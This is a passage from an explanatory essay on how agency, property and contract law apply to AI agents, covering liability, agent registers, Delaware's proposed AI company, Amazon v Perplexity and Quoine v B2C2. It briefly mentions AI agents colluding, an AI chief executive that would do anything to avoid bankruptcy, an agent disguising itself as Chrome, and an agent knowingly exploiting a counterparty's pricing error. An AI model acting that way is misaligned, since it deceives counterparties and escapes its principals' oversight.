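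In the common law, agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent acts for the principal, owes the principal loyalty, and stays under the principal's control. The agent can also be liable for losses, but this is of little use unless the agent has assets. An AI system isn't a legal person and owns nothing, so DeMott concludes that it is not the legal agent of its developer or its user, even if engineers call it an agent and it can work unsupervised. O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that because law imposes duties on persons, an AI system told to obey the law currently has no legal duties to obey.

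People can still be responsible for what the system does. The law firm Jones Walker summarises a paper by Gervais and Nay that separates an entity's status as a legal person from the attribution of conduct, and argues that attribution "can operate without status." A court can treat an AI system's act as the furniture maker's without deciding whether the system is a legal person.

DeMott thinks that parts of agency law, particularly the rules on authority, could help courts do this. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has told them they may do. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the employer's words or conduct. If a purchasing manager with secret orders never to pay more than £2 agrees to £2.40, the firm may still be bound, because the seller could not have known about the limit. DeMott suggests that similar reasoning could apply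 when a firm presents an AI tool to outsiders as able to make deals on its behalf.

Mik doubts that courts need apparent authority here, because if the system is a tool, its user is responsible anyway. The doctrine also assumes that the outsider sees both an agent and a principal, but someone dealing with a shop's bot may see only the shop. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik expects the doctrine to fit even less well when the outsider is another AI agent.

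Agency law also treats principals as knowing what their agents know, if that knowledge matters to the agents' duties. Applied to AI, this rule could treat the furniture maker as knowing everything its system had processed or might have inferred. DeMott sees some advantage in this, because claimants would not have to prove what went on inside an opaque system. Mik is warier, because it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows", if it knows anything at all.

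Even if the agent is treated as a tool, who bears the wholesaler's £50,000 loss depends on the liability rule. If users answer for whatever their tools do, the furniture maker pays. It then has a reason to limit how many queries the agent can send, to buy insurance, and to use agents only where they earn more than they are likely to cost. If the wholesaler must prove that somebody was careless, it bears any loss that nobody could have foreseen. Users and developers then have little reason to look for undiscovered dangers.

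Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable won't be enough. Users can't watch every step without losing the benefit of delegation, some will be bankrupt or abroad, and the threat of liability gives every user a reason to make their agents hard to trace. They compare holding only people liable to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murder of someone but could never punish the employee. The comparison is a little unfair to the tool view. Users who can't predict an agent's next step still decide how many agents to run and how much money to give them, and liability without proof of carelessness affects those decisions.

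### A register with an accountable owner

Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI system to writing an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every circumstance that may arise. Designers can't specify everything they want, so they can't be sure what the system is pursuing. If this is right, some unforeseen losses are bound to happen, and victims will need to find someone to pay for them. Hadfield favours a compulsory register of AI agents, which is meant to help victims identify who that is.

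Arbel and colleagues describe how such a register could store a public cryptographic key for each registered entity. An agent would sign its messages with the matching private key, and anyone could check the signature in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a bank's site is genuine. The register could also show the limits of the agent's authority, such as hardware purchases of up to £10,000 before the end of the year, so the seller would no longer have to guess what the buyer had secretly told its agent. An order outside those limits would fail.

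In this scheme the seller needn't learn the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a card payment, where the shop checks the card and the bank knows the customer. This protects privacy but complicates the record of unpaid judgments. An owner with an unpaid judgment can start again with a second agent, which reduces *K* to the price of registration, unless the register links the debt to the owner and to every other agent the owner registers.

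Registration could be compulsory, or it could be voluntary and encouraged with incentives. Arbel and colleagues think it must eventually be compulsory, because some people can't check the register, such as a pedestrian about to be hit by an AI-driven car, and others, such as money launderers, don't want to. Their proposal would require agents to carry credentials and businesses to verify them, with penalties for failing to do either.

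Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes to attract owners with three levels of registration:

- **Basic** registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- **Standard** registration gives it a defined legal status and offers legal protections as an inducement. Werbach's model is corporate law, where limited liability means that owners risk only what they have put in, unless they abuse the arrangement and a court "pierces the veil" to reach their own assets.
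- **Full** registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees payment up to a fixed sum. A smart contract, a program that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met, would hold it. The owner must also adopt a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

Werbach expects the information in the register to make an insurance market possible, which could let the system sustain itself without government mandates. By the reasoning above, only full registration gives a short-lived agent something to lose. An identifier alone raises *K* very little if the owner can quickly get another.

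A register helps the wholesaler find the furniture maker, but other rules decide whether the furniture maker owes the £50,000. If registered owners must pay regardless of fault, they have a reason to be careful, but also a reason to register agents through a company with no money. Under limited liability, the wholesaler recovers only what the agent's assets and bond cover and bears the rest of the loss. An owner who keeps the profits but bears only part of the losses has a reason to take more risk. An insurer might discourage this by charging more to cover riskier agents, although it would struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened.

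### A legal form of the agent's own

A legal person can hold rights and duties, own assets, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, though people don't generally consider them conscious. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that people would own and AI systems would run.

The owner of an A-corp gives a private key to an AI manager, which can issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to read prices, and another to spend up to $100. Whatever an AI system does with a valid key counts as the A-corp's act, even if the system misuses its permission. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its money.

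Arbel and colleagues expect this to solve the counting problem without a direct count. An AI system needs computing power and money to pursue its goals, whatever they are. A manager that gives broad permissions to a program with different goals may lose both, so it has a reason to share control only with programs it trusts. Managers that choose badly run out of money, and over time the surviving A-corps should act like single agents with consistent aims.

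The argument assumes that AI managers will value the company's future funds and act on that. Arbel and colleagues point sceptics to an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing penalties, but this does not show how a manager would behave over months with real money. They concede that an owner could take all the profits as dividends, leaving the AI manager with little to protect. To address this, they suggest that owners might let successful managers spend some of the money on the managers' own goals.

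A company can't lose more than it has, so when it is close to bankruptcy, it risks little from a court judgment and could gain a lot from a gamble. This is a problem with human managers too. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive, which has no money of its own to lose and can't be jailed, would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy.

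With an A-corp, the wholesaler would collect from the company's assets and bear the rest of the £50,000. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and partly because making owners pay for losses they couldn't have prevented deters nothing. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Unlike a passer-by, a wholesaler can at least check how much money an A-corp has before dealing with it.

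### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Delaware, where more than two million companies are registered. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) announced it in July. Nay runs the AI firm Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They argue that a ban would probably fail, and that without a legal home this trade will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

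The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and allow it only inside a supervised 30-month trial. An AI agent manages the AIC, which has exactly one owner, called its member. In the trial the member must be a Delaware company or similar entity, and an AIC can't own another AIC. Under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue at the agent's direction.

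AICs could deal only with organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member is shielded from liability, when the trial ends and where to complain. The AI agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training, and the agent is presumed to intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. The presumption about knowledge partly matches the rule that worries Mik, but it attributes the knowledge to the AIC, not to the member.

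The AIC is liable for its own debts, but the member is liable for fraud or wilful lawbreaking through the AIC, or for letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The member can also lose protection from liability if the AIC lacked adequate capital when it acted. To be adequately capitalized, the AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, hold at least the minimum cash that the secretary of state will set, and have assets worth more than its liabilities plus that minimum.

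The draft leaves members and creditors unsure who bears a loss nobody foresaw. Suppose the minimum capital is $50,000, the AIC has $60,000, and an unpredictable error leaves it owing $500,000. Under the section on the member's liability, creditors would get at most the $60,000. But another section obliges the member to add whatever capital the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, that duty would require the member to put in more than $490,000, and limited liability would protect the member very little. A court might well read the duty more narrowly, since the draft also rules out making a member pay an AIC's debts "by way of contribution" merely for being the member.

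The draft also contains something like an entry fee, an annual tax of $1,000 that each AIC owes whether it is honest or not. The first payment is due in June of the year after formation, so an AIC that cheats and disappears early may never pay it. If an AIC is insolvent, the state collects the tax before other creditors get anything. The minimum capital is more like a bond, because creditors can claim it and the member gets back whatever is left at the end. But money in a pledged or restricted account doesn't count towards the cash requirement, so the agent can spend the money meant to protect its victims, though the member must then replace it.

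Buying a clean name would be fairly hard, because each test needs a separate application listing past judgments and enforcement actions against the applicant and its key staff. The public would learn much less, because the public filing names the member, which may be another limited company, and the committee running the trial must generally keep applicants' records confidential. A wholesaler could look up who owns an AIC, but not how many complaints the committee had received about it. The A-corp proposal would instead require owners to disclose the human beings behind the company.

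The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the plan was written by the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm building it. The state also has money at stake. Company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026), and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of company would be a huge benefit. When a reporter asked the main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he replied that he didn't think a company would do that. But the draft rules out only banking and unlawful purposes, although the committee could refuse an application.

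Delaware has not enacted any of this. A legislator on the subcommittee responsible told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly wouldn't consider the proposal until 2027. Because the proposal imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee in Congress, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan. On 19 November, Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) still described it as a proposed law.

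## What AI agents can own, use and trade

A register may help the furniture maker find out who is selling the hinges, but it won't show whether the seller owns them. That depends on property law, which publicly establishes who decides what happens to a thing.

### Who decides about a thing

In *The Idea of Property in Law* (1997), the legal philosopher James Penner described someone walking through a car park. The walker doesn't know who owns the cars and has made no agreement with the owners, but knows to leave every car alone. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, while property also binds outsiders. This is workable because outsiders mostly just have to leave the property alone.

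Non-owners often have a reason to respect property even if nobody would punish them for ignoring it. Suppose that agents A and B both want to run a job on the same machine at noon. The slot is worth 8 to A's principal and 5 to B's. If both agents go ahead, both jobs crash and each principal loses 2.

| | B goes ahead | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes ahead** | −2, −2 | 8, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

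If everyone knows that the hour is A's, B does best to give way, because it would lose 2 by going ahead. The same is true for A if everyone knows that the hour is B's. Either assignment works without a penalty, much as either message format would have worked for the hinge order.

Without a public answer, neither agent can predict what the other will do. The game has one more equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random, A going ahead with probability 5/7 and B with probability 4/5. The jobs then crash with probability 4/7, and on average neither side gains anything from the machine.

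Giving way is worthwhile because it avoids a crash. Someone who copies a file without permission suffers no such loss, so rights over information depend much more on penalties and technical locks.

Ownership usually combines the right to use a thing, the right to keep others from using it, and the right to transfer it. The law can separate these rights. A tenant may live in a flat and keep strangers out, but can't sell it. A firm that rents a server may have no right to transfer the booking to another firm.

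### Trading an hour of computing

Suppose the hour belongs to B, although it is worth 8 to A and only 5 to B. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, a resource will end up in its most valuable use whoever owns it at first. A can offer B any price between 5 and 8. At 6.50, both are better off by 1.50, and the hour goes to the job worth 8. If A had owned the hour from the start, A would have kept it.

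Coase was mainly interested in what happens when bargaining has a cost, as it usually does. Moving the hour from B to A creates 3 of extra value, so the sale goes through only if finding each other, agreeing a price and switching the booking cost less than 3 in total. If they cost 4, B keeps the hour and uses it for the job worth 5. In that case, whom the law makes the owner affects how the machine is used as well as who profits from it. AI agents could make many such trades worthwhile by cutting the cost of a deal to almost nothing.

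Low bargaining costs don't help much if the right is unclear. Suppose B's contract with the cloud company clearly allows B to use the hour but is vague about resale. If A sees an even chance that the company will cancel a resold booking, the hour is worth only 4 to A instead of 8. B can get 5 by using it, so there is no sale. A would have to be at least 62.5% confident that the booking will stand. A dispute over who owns the hour can also prevent a sale. If B and a third agent are each certain that it is theirs, and each wants 5 to give it up, A would have to pay 10 for an hour worth 8.

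### Money, tokens, computing time and data

An AI agent can't own anything under existing law, so someone else holds the legal right to whatever it trades. The table shows the usual legal position for the main assets agents deal in.

| Asset | Who holds the legal right | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| **Money in an account** | The principal, as a claim against a bank or payment company | Permission to make payments |
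| **Digital tokens** | Usually the principal | A private key that can move them |
| **Computing time** | The principal, under a contract with a cloud company | Login details |
| **Data** | Often several people, under different laws | A copy, or access to one |
| **Access to a website** | The site's owner, which admits account holders on its own terms | The user's logged-in session |

The difference between having a right to an asset and controlling it matters most for tokens. A bank balance is a record of what the bank owes, so the bank can block a suspicious payment and sometimes reverse it. On most blockchains, whoever has the private key can move the token, and no one can undo the transfer. If an agent sends a token to a thief, courts have to decide whether the old owner is entitled to get it back.

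English law traditionally divided personal property into things that someone can physically possess, such as hinges, and things that someone can claim only by legal action, such as debts. A bitcoin is neither, because nobody can physically possess it and nobody owes it. English judges had treated such tokens as property in several cases, but on uncertain grounds. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removed the doubt for England, Wales and Northern Ireland by confirming that a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. The Act leaves the courts to decide which assets qualify and what rights their owners have.

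American law is more detailed. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most states have adopted, covers "controllable electronic records", which include many blockchain tokens. To control such a record, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all of its benefit, and must have the exclusive power to stop others from doing so and to transfer control. They must also be able to show that they hold these powers, for example with a cryptographic key. This test closely follows the three rights to use, exclude and transfer.

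Article 12 also protects innocent buyers. Suppose a thief takes a token from the furniture maker and sells it to the wholesaler. If the wholesaler pays for it in good faith, gains control of it and has no notice of the theft, it keeps the token, and the furniture maker can only pursue the thief. Stolen hinges, by contrast, would normally go back to their owner. The rule makes trade cheaper because buyers needn't investigate where every token came from, but victims of theft bear the loss. A buyer can have notice of a theft it had reason to know about, and a buyer whose AI agent can search a token's whole history in a second may have more reason to know than a person buying without one.

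The principal's rights to computing time depend almost entirely on the cloud company's terms, which is why resale was the weak point in the example above.

Several areas of law apply to data. Copyright may protect the wording of a report but not the facts in it, while confidentiality, privacy law and contract may each give someone some control over the same file. In the 2014 English case *Your Response v Datateam*, a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to release it until the publisher paid. A garage can keep a car until the customer pays for repairs, but the Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess a database in that way.

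An AI agent's skills are also data, so others can copy them. In Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, sixteen simulated route-planning agents and sixteen exact copies of their planning skill competed for four computing slots to carry out 64 paid tasks. The simulation ran under three sets of rules:

- The copy becomes an independent supplier, which owns the skill, does the work and keeps the payment.
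- The original owner licenses the copy and receives the payment, while a temporary program does the work and then disappears.
- The copy becomes a successor to the original. The two share the duty to do the job, and whichever does it receives the payment.

The routes and completion times were identical under all three, although different parties owned the copies, owed the work and received the money. The software's behaviour therefore doesn't determine who owns a copied skill. Gurney's simulation doesn't show which rules are best, because every task succeeded, so nobody had to answer for a failure. Computing slots were scarce throughout, so there was still something to compete for even though skills were easy to copy.

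### Shopping on someone else's website

Amazon wants to be able to turn AI agents away from its store, as a shopkeeper can turn away a customer. Its main dispute is with the AI search company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can buy things through a customer's Amazon account. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store.

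Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was trespassing, and that using "code rather than a lockpick" made no difference, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon put her order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and lifted the order on 4 August.

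The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper had accessed Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

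*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, points out that a developer might still be liable under the same statutes if it controlled its agent more closely or if its own servers contacted the website. An agent running on the developer's servers might therefore break the law by doing the same shopping that is lawful from a customer's laptop.

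The August ruling also judged only how likely Amazon was to win at trial. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges did leave Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both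 moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

A contract gives Amazon a weaker right than the one it sought under the hacking statutes. Those statutes apply to everybody, as property rights do, whereas terms of service bind only the customers who accepted them. Amazon can close a customer's account, but it may struggle to hold a developer to terms the developer never accepted. It can also block any agent it recognises, which is presumably one reason it wants agents to identify themselves.

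In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems whichever way the law goes. If websites put more restrictions in their terms, people could incur serious liability just by browsing without checking those terms. But websites need some legal way to fend off attacks, and Amazon had made its wishes clear.

Coase's reasoning helps separate the value of access from the dispute over who profits. Suppose a shopper gains £3 by using an agent and the shop loses £1 in advertising. Letting the agent in creates a net £2 of value. If the shop may exclude agents, the developer has to pay the shop at least £1 a visit, and could afford up to £3 if it charged the shopper for the full benefit. If shoppers may bring any agent they like, the shop is paid nothing. The agent gets in either way, provided a deal costs less than £2 to make.

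### Auctions from an equal start

Who owns the hour of computing also affects how much each agent ends up with. If B owns it, B ends up with 6.50 and A with 1.50. If A owns it, A gets 8 and B gets nothing. Clear rights make trade easier, but they also determine who starts out rich. This inequality persists when people trade through agents, since a wealthy person's agent can outbid a poor person's even when the poor person needs the hour more.

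*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. This resembles a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwrecked people bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. His auction continues until nobody would rather have someone else's share. Equal budgets keep differences in wealth from distorting the bids, so a high bid shows how much something matters to the bidder compared with the other things they want.

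In one of Tomašev and colleagues' scenarios, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way receives a payment in the special currency. Suppose assistants A and B each start with 100 credits, and the room is worth 60 credits to A's user and 40 to B's. If A takes the room and pays B 25, A's user is ahead by 35 and B's by 25. Neither user would want to swap places, because A's user would then gain only the payment of 25, and B's user would gain only 15, the room's value of 40 minus the payment. The same is true of any payment between 20 and 30. B also now has 125 credits to spend on something its user cares about more.

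Equal budgets leave several sources of inequality in place. If each agent received 100 credits, a firm could run ten copies and collect 1,000, so the system would have to allot credits per person rather than per agent. Tomašev and colleagues also cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. And they suggest that people might be able to exchange agent currencies for ordinary money. A user who bought nine other people's credits could then bid 1,000 against somebody else's 100. The sellers would have the cash, but the auction would again favour the rich. Banning such exchanges would prevent this but make the currency much less useful.

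The holiday example also doesn't account for the hotel, which owns the room. If the assistants bid against each other, the price would rise to about 40. If A instead pays B 25 to drop out, which would be collusion in an ordinary auction, A may get the room for the hotel's minimum price, and both guests would gain at the hotel's expense.

An equal start therefore answers the objection well for things that nobody owns yet, such as computing time that a government plans to give away, but much less well for existing property. Equal credits wouldn't give anyone a share of Amazon's website or a cloud company's machines unless the owners chose to sell for credits or the state took the property.

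### Licensing creative work between agents

AI developers already pay for some of the writing, music and pictures they use. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Deals of this size can cover legal fees, but a deal with a single photographer usually can't.

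Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate access, credit and payment on behalf of creators and users. Suppose a developer would gain 50p from using a photograph, and the photographer expects to lose 10p in other sales. A licence would create 40p of value, too little to justify £200 in legal fees. If two agents can negotiate the licence at a cost of 5p, the developer and photographer have 35p left to share. A photographer with thousands of pictures might then earn a useful amount from them.

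This works only if the developer needs permission. American courts are still deciding when training an AI model on copyrighted work is fair use, which requires no licence, and Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of 97 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in March 2026. Suppose both sides think there is an 80% chance that the developer may use the photograph for free. The developer then has only a 20% chance of needing a licence, and would pay at most 10p for one instead of 50p. However fast the agents negotiate, this uncertainty reduces the value of a deal from 40p to 8p, or 3p after the agents' costs.

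Another criticism, which Jurcys and Fenwick anticipate, is that one work adds very little to a large model. If the photograph is worth 0.1p to the developer rather than 50p, even a negotiation that costs 5p is too expensive. Agents would have to license works in bulk or charge for uses where a particular work matters, such as a search answer based mainly on one article. Jurcys and Fenwick also warn that agents could fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and they want human institutions to supervise the market.

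Lower licensing costs partly answer the objection about unequal starting wealth. Big publishers can now sell their archives while individual creators are mostly left out, so lower costs would help the creators most. But an agent negotiates for the copyright owner, who often isn't the person who made the work. Taylor Swift, whom Jurcys and Fenwick use as an example, didn't own the recordings of her first six albums for years, because her contract gave them to her record label. An agent licensing those recordings would have earned money for the label's owners, and lower costs would have let them earn it faster.

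## How agreements made by AI agents become binding

A price agreed between two agents is worth little if either side can freely back out of the deal. Suppose that an hour after the hinge sale at £1.85 each, another buyer offers the wholesaler £2.10. Contract law gives the wholesaler a reason to keep to the first deal, because breaking it means paying compensation. Contract law also settles many points that the two agents never discussed.

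### Offer and acceptance with nobody watching

A contract usually begins when one side accepts the other's offer. English law judges agreement mainly by outward conduct, so the hinge sale can bind both firms even though nobody at either firm knew about it. Judges have long applied this approach to machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the High Court took a similar view of insurers whose software issued policies automatically. The policies bound the insurers even before the insurers knew about them.

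In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), 49 states have enacted the statute. New York has not, but the federal E-SIGN Act applies many of the same rules there. The drafters mostly had simple programs in mind, but in their official comments they anticipated software that could learn from experience and left courts free to extend the rule to it.

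The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2024), has written a similar law for countries to adopt, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, because its terms are in computer code, or because it relies on changing data such as a market price. The agents' messages must still amount to an offer and an acceptance.

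The UN General Assembly endorsed the Model Law on Automated Contracting without a vote on 4 December 2024 (UN General Assembly, 2024). More than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce (UN Information Service, 2024), but a status table dated 1 September 2026 suggests that no country had enacted this one by then. The table covers eleven other model laws and has no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2026). A newer Commonwealth model law is meant to make adoption easier, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

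Rules like these let agents make agreements without first negotiating what counts as one. They would struggle to settle that on their own, because their agreement about it would also need something to make it binding.

### Whose contract it is

The model law also settles who has made the contract. The two firms can agree on a procedure, such as treating any order signed with a particular cryptographic key as the furniture maker's. If they haven't, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system to take it, even if the result was unexpected. If the agent orders 40,000 hinges instead of 4,000, the order is still the furniture maker's, though the rules on mistake may release it from the contract. Agency law's rules on authority are therefore needed less.

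According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, the tribunal in the Air Canada case reached a similar result without a special statute, even though the airline had argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The law also has rules for errors. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant a price per piece. There were about three skins to the pound, so the buyer would have paid about a third of the intended price. The court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised the seller had made a mistake.

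This rule is harder to apply when two programs make the deal and nobody on either side knows about it at the time. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using software that set its own prices. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. The program stopped placing new orders, and over the next six days the old ones ran down. B2C2's software normally calculated its price from other traders' orders. When too few were left, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen. That was about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

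The shortage of orders also caused Quoine's system to flag two customers who might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breaking its rule that completed trades were irreversible.

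Four of the five appeal judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. In their view, each trade became binding when one program accepted the other's offer. Both programs had worked as designed, so the customers were mistaken about how reliable the exchange was, not about the terms of the trades. Even if the customers had been mistaken about the terms, Quoine would have had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of the mistake. The majority judged B2C2's knowledge by what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

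The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought B2C2 should not keep a windfall it had at once recognised as an error, when undoing the trades would hurt nobody else. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that people who choose to trade through programs give up the chance to review each bargain before it binds them, and that judges shouldn't restore that chance afterwards.

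### When the agent notices the mistake

The majority's test suits software like B2C2's, which always gave the same output for the same input. To learn why it had asked for 10 bitcoin, someone could find the relevant code and question the programmer. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, the contract scholar David Hoffman argues that this made the case relatively easy, and that the agents now closing deals are nothing like that program. A language model's developer probably never thought about hinges, and the furniture maker may have told its agent only to get a good price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* finds that Singapore's law leaves unclear whose state of mind counts in such cases.

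Suppose the wholesaler's agent misreads a price list and offers the hinges at 18.5p instead of £1.85. The furniture maker's agent writes in its working notes that this is probably a mistake, and accepts at once. Whether the contract is binding could depend on which test a court uses.

| Test | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority in Quoine** | Did the people who programmed or ran the buyer's agent know, or should they have known, that only a mistaken seller would agree to such a price, and did they mean to exploit this? | The sale stands, unless someone told the agent to look for pricing errors |
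| **Mance's dissent** | Would a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances have seen an obvious error? | The wholesaler can undo the sale if nobody else would lose by it |
| **Article 8 of the model law** | Was the price one the seller couldn't reasonably have expected, and did the buyer know this, or should it have known? | The buyer can't rely on the price |

Under the majority's test, the furniture maker could keep a bargain that it would have lost if an employee had noticed the same error. Firms would then have a reason to let agents do their buying and to avoid reading the agents' notes. A court could prevent this by treating the firm as knowing whatever its agent noticed. But a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match what led to its answer, so the notes would be imperfect evidence.

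The other two tests depend less on what anyone actually thought, but neither is settled law in England. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted that English cases, on balance, reject the flexible relief that Mance favoured. Article 8 is optional even for countries that enact the rest of the model law.

American law also protects individuals who make a mistake when dealing with a seller's program. Someone who types 40 instead of 4 in an order can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error, provided that they act promptly and haven't benefited from the goods. The parties can't remove this right by contract. Stanford Law School applies it to mistakes by AI shopping agents too, although the statute refers to an error "made by the individual". The right wouldn't help either firm in the hinge sale, because neither is an individual.

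### A contract that doesn't mention the port

If the firms later disagree about whether "4,000" meant hinges or boxes of hinges, a court will ask what a reasonable person in their position would have understood. A total price of £7,400 at £1.85 each clearly points to single hinges. The agents can therefore leave some words undefined, and a judge can interpret them without having to work out what happened inside a neural network.

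Some disputes concern things the contract doesn't mention. The law fills many of these gaps with default rules, terms that apply when the parties haven't agreed on the point. Suppose the two agents discuss only quantity and price. Under England's Sale of Goods Act 1979, the wholesaler must have the right to sell the hinges, the hinges must be of satisfactory quality, and they must arrive within a reasonable time. The buyer must pay on delivery. Businesses can change most of these terms.

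It is often sensible to leave gaps in a contract, because a clause can cost more to negotiate than it is expected to save. Suppose a port closure disrupts one delivery in 500, and a clause about it would save the two firms £300 when it does. The clause is worth 60p per contract, far less than a lawyer's time. Two agents that could negotiate it for 5p should include it, so contracts between agents may cover many more possibilities than contracts between people. Agents would still leave some gaps. If the closure were a hundred times rarer, the clause would be worth only 0.6p, less than the cost of negotiating it, and agents can't negotiate over an event that neither has thought of.

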